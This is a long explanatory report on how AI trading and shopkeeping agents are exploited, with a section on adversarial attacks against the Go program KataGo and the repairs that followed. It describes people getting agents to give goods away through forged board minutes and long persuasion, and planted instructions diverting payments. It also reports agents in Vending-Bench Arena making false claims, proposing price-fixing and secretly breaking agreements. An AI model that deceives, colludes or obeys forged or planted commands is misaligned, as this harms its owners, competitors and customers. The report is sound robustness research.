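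A fixed software check could more reliably prevent outright losses. Liang and Xu recommend one that verifies the profit on every contract before a weaker model can accept it. In ultimatum bargaining, such a check would block any share below 30. An opponent couldn't get around it with a story about swapped shares, because the check would use only the numbers. It would work equally well for credulous and inconsistent agents without changing how either chooses, but an opponent could still take nearly all of the gain.

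An opponent that can search again is a harder test of rules drawn from past defeats. Wang and colleagues report preliminary results in which the repaired agents withstood newly optimised opponents in most settings, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures. Researchers have studied that cycle more closely in a Go program. Huang and colleagues doubt written rules because the person writing them has to imagine the trick first. Rules based on a search avoid some of that difficulty, because an opponent has already found the tricks they cover.

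## How often do agents lose this way in working markets?

Other companies besides Walmart let software negotiate purchases with real money. According to Liang and Xu, Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. A program called FishBargain haggles for people who sell second-hand goods online. Liang and Xu don't say how often these agents make bad deals, or how often an opponent tricks them into one.

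It would be hard to measure how often agents lose this way in working markets. A company would have to know which of its agent's deals were worse than the alternatives, and which of those the other side had deliberately caused. It would also have little reason to publish the results, since they would show suppliers that tricks work. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes deception and manipulation between competing agents as "insufficiently measured" even in simulations. The closest evidence comes from a few supervised trials with real money and from simulated markets where most opponents were ordinary agents.

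### A shop whose customers tried to fool it

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave.

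Customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also lost money without being persuaded. It offered metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without researching them, and when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

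One episode looks like inconsistency. Claudius was offering Anthropic employees a 25% discount when one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the shop's costs or customers had changed.

Claudius may instead have lost track of the decision, since it couldn't see the shop's whole history at once and relied on notes. Or it may have consistently agreed with whoever was talking to it, which would lead it to end discounts when an employee criticised them and bring them back when the next customer asked for one. Anthropic suspects something similar, that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Such an agent could be consistent and still lose its owner's money, because it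 would be pursuing the wrong goal.

### What the repairs changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had a customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it could always see what it had paid for each item. A second agent, Seymour Cash, managed Claudius, setting sales targets and deciding on requests for special treatment.

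After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic doesn't give the amounts, so the shop may have lost more or less in total than before. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $5 loses $150. If it cuts the discounts to 20 and triples the refunds to 30, it loses $170.

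Cash, the manager, refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. The shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

Requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product worked much better. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The check addressed one cause of the earlier losses, which was that customers could profit when Claudius guessed a product's cost badly.

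The shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It is unclear how much the repairs helped, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce its losses even if it had not become better at refusing them.

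Some customers had moved on to other tricks. An engineer asked the shop to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's price range. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. A 1958 US law forbids this kind of bet on onion prices. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law.

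In another case, Claudius held a vote on the manager's name, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Claudius was too ready to believe what it was told, and checking prices wouldn't have prevented that.

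### Handing the shop to journalists

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern described the three-week test in an article that To Vima republished. The first version followed its rules while only a few people were in the chat. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists.

One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then declared a free-for-all, meant to last a day. Another reporter made up a company rule, claimed that the shop was breaking it, and told Claudius to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a live fish and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation 5, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

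The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, did better at first. It ended the free promotion and refused requests for lower prices. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a forged company charter and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

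False beliefs explain the board episode better than inconsistency does. If a real board had ordered the shop to stop charging, the agent would have been right to obey. The Soviet episode is harder to classify. It took over a hundred messages, and Anthropic and Andon Labs said the long conversations may have filled the agent's working memory and made it lose track of its goals.

The test shows that determined people could beat both versions within weeks, but it doesn't measure the rate of loss in ordinary trade. Seventy people tried one approach after another in a chat where they could see what worked and adapt. A normal shop's customers have less time and more to lose from forging documents. There are also few real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven agent-run vending machines, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms.

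Most importantly, the exploiters were people. Most agents in the negotiation experiments were poor at using an advantage, and none had to invent a board of directors, as people did here. But an agent could send 140 messages far more easily than a reporter could, so the difference between people and agents may not last.

### Agents that traded for 69 people

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

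Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price.

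Nobody lost real money this way, because everyone in the real-money market had an Opus agent. The estimates may also be slightly too high, since Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as haggling over them.

The results show a difference in ability rather than targeted exploitation. In one example, the Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. The Haiku agent sold for less mainly because it started lower and attracted less competition among buyers.

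Some participants told their agents to be aggressive. These agents asked for more because their owners had set higher prices, but once Anthropic adjusted for this, aggression had no clear effect on what sellers received or buyers paid. This suggests that simple pressure doesn't reliably make these models give in, but the evidence isn't strong, because the market was small and friendly and nobody was searching for tactics that worked.

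One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The seller had done nothing wrong. The agent had learned about him in an interview that lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody had told it that he already had that snowboard.

People with the weaker model didn't notice that they were worse off. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with the stronger model rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Even large losses put little selection pressure on agents if users don't notice them.

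### Shoppers that take the first offer

Competition can protect an inconsistent agent only if the agent compares offers, and many agents don't. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation by Microsoft researchers, agents acting for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses, sent messages, received proposals and paid. All the models tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third.

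An agent loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers. But if it favors the first offer even when prices differ, a restaurant that charges $12 and replies instantly could win the order over one that charges $10 and replies a minute later. The cheaper restaurant then can't force the other to lower its price.

A choice that depends on the order of the offers usually counts as inconsistent. Here it might be a sensible way to save time, as when a person stops at the first decent restaurant. That defence is weaker for an agent that has been told to find the lowest price and can easily wait for other replies.

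When agents' searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got close to the best possible result. These losses came from poor searching, not from anything an opponent did.

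The researchers also had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Planted instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulator when the agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two small models also paid more to businesses that used fake awards and reviews. All these tactics work by creating false beliefs or disguising commands. The businesses didn't adapt their text to each model, so a determined manipulator might have done better.

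### Buyers that reveal their budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how often agents broke their owners' limits. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property, each playing both buyer and seller. Sellers knew the wholesale cost and had orders never to sell below it, while buyers had orders never to exceed a set budget.

The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget as a buyer 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. The rates were 2.2% and 0.7% for GPT-4.1, and 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These are old models by the standards of late 2026. The test was also unusually hard, because in some negotiations the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so any deal had to break one side's limit and the right choice was to walk away. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price.

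Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the listed retail price. In conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller then based its offers on that number. For example, a buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might reveal this and end up paying $1,150.

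This is the loss in these ordinary markets that comes closest to exploitation through inconsistency. The seller gains by steering the buyer to a price above the list price, which the buyer saw at the start. The seller can do this by asking a question and using the answer, without lying. But the buyer may instead have wrongly concluded that the list price was no longer available. Most of the stronger models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and both DeepSeek models, never overpaid this way.

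Larger budgets also led to smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points in the average discount between the best and worst budget levels. A buyer told to get the lowest price has no reason to accept $950 just because it could afford $1,200, so part of this gap may be inconsistency. But a buyer with a low budget can close a deal only at a low price, which raises the average discount among completed deals even if the buyer bargains no harder.

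Zhu and colleagues also found that, against DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 itself did, and received 7% to 14% less as sellers.

### Contracts worse than no contract

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the weakest group of models had a 19.2% rate of losing contracts, nearly all of it due to two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%). The third model in the group, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 2.9%.

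The agents had explicit orders to reject such contracts, and each was negotiating with a copy of itself. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, the buyer had overestimated how much it would earn from the goods. This is easy to do if the buyer ignores variation in demand. Suppose a shop sells an item for $60, and demand averages 80 units but varies by about 10 either way. If the shop orders 80 units, it can't sell more than 80 when demand is high, and it has some left over when demand is low, so it sells about 76 on average and earns about $4,560. A buyer that multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800, and may agree to pay $4,700.

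In the other 29 cases, the seller accepted less than its costs. A seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, which may be why sellers made fewer of these mistakes.

Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies with each other instead of with copies of themselves. Three of the 1,440 negotiations ended in a losing contract, each with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. That is too few to show that the opponent made the difference.

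These rates probably overstate what a company would see with the same models. Liang and Xu left out the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-offs that firms normally put around such agents, because they wanted to measure the models alone.

More recent models can miss possible gains by asking for too much. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in trades and auctions in which every agent in a market ran on the same model. In one auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when the agents knew only who valued the goods most and who had the lowest costs, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

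With exact figures, each side tried to claim nearly all of the gain from trade. If a buyer who values an item at $80 bids $45, and a seller whose cost is $40 asks $75, they don't trade, although any price between $40 and $80 would have benefited both. Neither side gets the $40 that the trade would have produced, so this isn't exploitation. An agent that demands too much loses trades, but it may be harder to talk into a terrible deal.

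### Shopkeeping agents in competition

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents, usually four, each manage a vending business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agents can see one another's prices, send private emails, and trade goods or money. Andon Labs instructs them to run the business profitably, and neither encourages nor forbids deception.

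Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, covering 13 models. They counted 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Every simulation had at least one such email.

The figure for misaligned emails is not a rate of exploitation. About a fifth of these emails proposed collusion, such as fixing prices, which mainly hurts customers. About two thirds contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. Many of these may have been mistakes, since an agent that wrongly says it has paid could be cheating a competitor or could just have poor records. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 131 of the false claims, and none confirmed an intention to deceive, though the summaries leave a lot out. The study also counts what agents wrote and doesn't measure what the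 recipients lost.

Li and colleagues found no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones. That fits the results of Project Deal, where the stronger model got better prices without having to target anyone.

An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor was more likely to send one back, with odds about 1.65 times as high. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that agents might also respond to bad treatment by copying it, which wouldn't make them more consistent.

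Some models did try to gain power over their competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the rival's prices. In a later contest, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting it. Kimi K3 probably believed the agreement still held, since it could only have learned otherwise by watching prices. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could have made the same mistake.

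Agents may also become easier to cheat from one version to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player version of the test includes dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one simulation, it spent over $9,000 on a worthless membership upgrade. For comparison, Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with an average of just over $8,000.

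Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. It did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less. Andon Labs attributes this to long reasoning filling the model's working memory, which made it summarise and discard its history more often and so forget more. If so, better records would help it more than a better decision rule.

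### The rates side by side

The figures below count different things, from losing contracts to suspicious emails, so they can't be averaged into one rate. In every row except the two shops, the agent faced an ordinary agent or a fixed trick. In the shops, it faced people who kept trying until something worked.

| Setting | Opponent | Loss or loss rate | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, office shop | Anthropic employees | No rate published; many discounts, some free items and sales below cost | Eagerness to please, unresearched prices |
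| Project Vend, newsroom | About 70 journalists | Both versions cut all prices to zero; the first lost over $1,000 | False claims and forged documents |
| Project Deal, Haiku 4.5 | Other Claude agents | $2.68 less as seller, $2.45 more as buyer, compared with Opus 4.5 | Weaker bargaining |
| *Magentic Marketplace*, ordinary offers | Businesses that replied first | Took the first offer 60–100% of the time; cost unknown | Failure to compare offers |
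| *Magentic Marketplace*, planted orders | Businesses with fixed manipulative text | From almost no payments diverted (Sonnet 4.5) to often all of them (GPT-4o) | Obeying disguised commands |
| Zhu and colleagues, buyers | Profit-seeking sellers | 0.4–11.8% over budget | Failure to follow limits |
| Zhu and colleagues, sellers | Discount-seeking buyers | 0.3–7.9% below cost | Failure to follow limits |
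| Liang and Xu, weakest models | Copies of themselves | 19.2% of contracts worse than none | Miscalculation |
| Liang and Xu, strongest models | Strongest models from other companies | 3 of 1,440 contracts worse than none | Unclear |
| Erdogan and colleagues, Opus 5.5 in an auction with full information | Copies of itself | 36% of possible gains missed | Excessive demands |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Competing shopkeeping agents | 12.6% of emails misaligned; losses not measured | False claims, many perhaps mistaken |
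| Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 | Fraudulent suppliers | About 30 times the losses of Opus 4.7 | Credulity, perhaps forgetting |

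## What happened when a Go program was repaired after each defeat?

In the office shop and the markets, the model, the tools and the customers often changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell what any one repair achieved. The effects of repairs are easier to isolate for KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Since 2022, researchers have trained opponents to beat KataGo, its developers have repaired it, and the researchers have trained new opponents against the repaired versions.

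In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### How KataGo learns and chooses

KataGo learned by self-play, playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its neural network based on who won. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, the program searches ahead by trying out promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. Each position it examines counts as one visit. More visits make the program slower but stronger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that a version from late 2023 needs only 64 visits a move to be superhuman.

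In theory, self-play should remove weaknesses, because any weakness gives the other side a way to win. Idealised versions provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a program playing itself exploits only the mistakes it can recognise. If both sides misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the error, so the program doesn't learn to correct it.

### An opponent that plays badly and wins

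In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but while planning its moves it could query KataGo's network to see what KataGo would play in a given position. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

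The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed before removing them, the attacker passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

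The researchers then added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

They trained a second attacker against this version, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. (The name refers to a ring of stones, and is unrelated to cyclic preferences.) The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

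This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits a move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, so it does not win by being the better player. People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot a head start of nine free stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

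Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting either weakness, so ordinary opponents put no pressure on the developers to fix them. That pressure came only after researchers used an adaptive opponent to find the weaknesses and published the results.

### Training on examples of the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further against repaired versions, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

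Tseng and colleagues continued the contest for another year. They trained one new attacker against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and another against a network from May 2024. All the attackers in this table used some form of the cyclic attack:

| KataGo network | Repair | New attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | New attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
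| May 2023 | Five months of training on example positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | A year of such training | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | Further examples, including some from the newest attackers | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The later repairs did not steadily lower the attackers' win rate. The attackers had different amounts of training, and some found better variants than others, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean KataGo got worse at defending itself. The last attacker also beat the December 2023 network more often than the attacker trained against that network did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits.

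Each repair stopped the attack it was aimed at. After the developers added positions from the December attacker's games, its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But the next attacker needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, where a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day. KataGo had used about 41,500 by then. Tseng and colleagues report that the whole defence cut the original attacker's win rate to zero, but that retraining the attacker brought it back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.

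KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones, then needs to take one back. But the attacker has set up the board so that recapturing would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more. Training on examples fixed this too, and the attacker then won none of 200 games.

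### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to repair KataGo until no attacks were left. They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

With a modest amount of search, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The researchers also trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power behind the program it beat. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

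The 5% figure makes attacking look as if it took less computing power than it did, because about three quarters of the program's computing power had gone into learning Go in the first place. The fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, while retraining KataGo in all nine rounds took 282. Within those rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

Finding a new weakness took much more effort than repairing a known one. The attackers still had the advantage because they needed only one weakness and could look for it after the repair was finished. The repairs also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When the final version played the unrepaired original, with 4,096 visits each, the original won 66% of the games.

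### A different kind of network

Perhaps the weakness came from the design of the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached about the level of top human players when it searched heavily, and won two of three games against professionals.

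The original attacker, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the new program. Counting its earlier training, the attacker had used over four times as much computing power as its target, whereas the other attacks needed relatively little. Still, the result shows that changing the type of network doesn't remove the weakness.

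Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only faces opponents that play the way it does may learn a method of judging whether groups are safe that works in nearly every game it plays but fails badly for rings.

### One idea, learned many times

A person would see nearly all these attacks as the same trick. The group inside the ring can be large, small or diamond-shaped, but the usual defence is to capture that group before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks almost every time, and that someone who can beat one cyclic attack could almost certainly beat them all.

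KataGo had to learn the variants one at a time. After each round it could beat all the earlier attackers, but its training data still included games against them all. When the next attacker changed the shape of the inner group, KataGo lost again.

Still, training on examples of the attack seems to have affected something specific to rings, without giving the program a rule that covered all of them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's internal activity differed sharply between the two, but only in a few places, and the training had changed the network in those same places.

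According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that somebody can always find another. The results lie between these possibilities. Every successful attack except the pass trick and the gift attack used a ring, which suggests that there are only a few kinds of serious weakness. But the rings come in so many forms that nine rounds did not cover them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program safe, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them.

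### Was KataGo inconsistent?

KataGo's opponents exploited it by getting it to lose games it could have won, but its preferences didn't conflict. It aims mainly to win, with some weight on the size of the margin, and in every position it uses the same search to look for the move that it estimates will serve those aims best. Its estimates were wrong, so its defeats look more like the result of a false belief than of conflicting preferences.

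KataGo, however, had accurate and complete information, because Go involves no chance and both players can see the whole board. Its error resembles that of Liang and Xu's buyers, who had the right figures but miscalculated.

The estimates were inconsistent in one sense. A position can't be winning if the opponent has a reply that wins against every defence, yet KataGo's network sometimes gives a position a 99% chance of winning and gives almost no chance to the positions that follow the opponent's best reply. Looking further ahead reveals the conflict, which is why the program blunders less when it searches more. But a player who changes their mind after thinking longer usually isn't inconsistent in the sense used here, because they have worked out something they didn't know before.

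Rotating the board would be a better test of consistency than varying the cyclic attack, because a rotated position is strictly the same problem described differently, while the attack's variants put the stones in different places. According to Wang, Gleave and colleagues, KataGo by default averages its network's move suggestions over rotations and reflections of the board, which makes it less likely to fail a rotation test.

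KataGo therefore shows that consolidation does not always prevent exploitation. Apart from the added rule about passing, it already had a uniform decision procedure, and its opponents still exploited it. A bargaining agent that ranked every deal by expected profit could lose in the same way if an opponent found a type of contract whose profit it misjudged. After the defeats, the developers tried to correct KataGo's estimates for particular positions rather than change how it chooses moves.

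### Newer networks and defences

These results date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has improved a lot since. KataGo's website lists a larger type of network from May 2024 and two stronger models from March and April 2026. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger type because it would have required changes to their software. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But nobody seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown whether they are still vulnerable.

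The best evidence that a better design can help comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), in which Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a network of alternating convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. They then played it against the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded in 23.9% of games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same games.

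The improvement came from the design rather than from examples of the attack, so it wasn't a patch. But Ju and colleagues tested the design only against the old attacker. KataGo's networks also did well against old attackers, often much better than this design did, and then lost to new ones.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a head start of two stones and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a contest over territory without a fierce fight in the middle, so it doesn't look like a cyclic attack. That attack was powerful enough for an expert to beat an older version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin, playing by ordinary means, won with a two-stone head start of his own.

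*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the same cycle in machine learning generally, in which new attacks get around defences built against earlier ones. Some newer defences do better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model alongside another model that kept looking for ways to make it answer harmful requests. Researchers then tested the training against other attack methods that adapt to their target. On one model, two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 45% and 49% of the time before the training, and 7% and 10% afterwards. The success rate of a third method, of a different kind, fell only from 62% to 25%. This defence worked better than KataGo's did against new attackers, but it was again weaker against attacks less like those in the training.

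### What carries over to bargaining

In some ways, a bargaining agent should be harder to protect than KataGo. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, while a negotiator can send any message. KataGo was also vulnerable despite being much better at Go than any human. The attacker needed years of chip time to find ways to beat KataGo, whereas the opponents that beat GPT-5.2 and other models at bargaining needed a few dozen rewritten prompts.

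Attackers might not need private access to the agent. The cyclic attacker trained only on KataGo, yet it beat two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Someone could practise on a free language model and then try the attacks they find on a commercial one.

A bargaining agent built on a language model has an advantage over KataGo because it can be given a general warning in a single sentence. KataGo's developers could not tell it to capture the inner group first, so they had to show it thousands of positions. This difference may explain why rules drawn from past defeats held up in most settings when opponents searched again for exploits, though those results are preliminary.

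A bargaining agent can also walk away, which makes it easier to limit the damage with a fixed rule. The rule about passing is the only repair in KataGo's history that nobody has reported getting around. It ruled out the losing action, so the program didn't have to recognise the trick. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, found a similar pattern. Its automated attacker rewrites its planted instructions to get past whatever filter is in use. The defences that held up best limited where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, instead of trying to detect malicious text. The profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would work similarly, but it wouldn't help an agent that had misjudged the contract's value, as KataGo misjudged the ring.

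## Do developers of language-model agents patch failures or train a general rule?

Developers patch individual failures and also train general rules, but the most general rule they are known to train into their agents is about whose instructions to obey. An agent can learn that rule well and still choose inconsistently between deals. Published responses to manipulation range from adding a sentence to a prompt to very large training runs against an automated attacker. Training for consistency itself has so far been limited to research.

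### Repairs outside the model

The narrowest response is to add a line to the agent's prompt that warns it about one trick. This takes little effort and works immediately. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it had found weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It dealt with most of them by updating the prompt on claude.ai, and was still working on a training fix for later models. A developer whose shop agent gives away too many discounts could likewise change the prompt first and fix the problem through training later.

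A prompt rule works only if the model follows it, so a developer who needs more certainty can put the rule in ordinary code. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested software that checks each message in a negotiation before the other side receives it. The software sends back any message that breaks a rule, such as a fixed deadline. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its last one, the software passes the offer on but flags it as a possible mistake.

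In their main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good more highly. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers. In the basic version, splitting both goods evenly produces only 75% as much value. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the software reduced the standard deviation of the results from 15 to 8 percentage points but raised the average only from 76% to 78%. With Llama 4 Scout, the results hardly changed.

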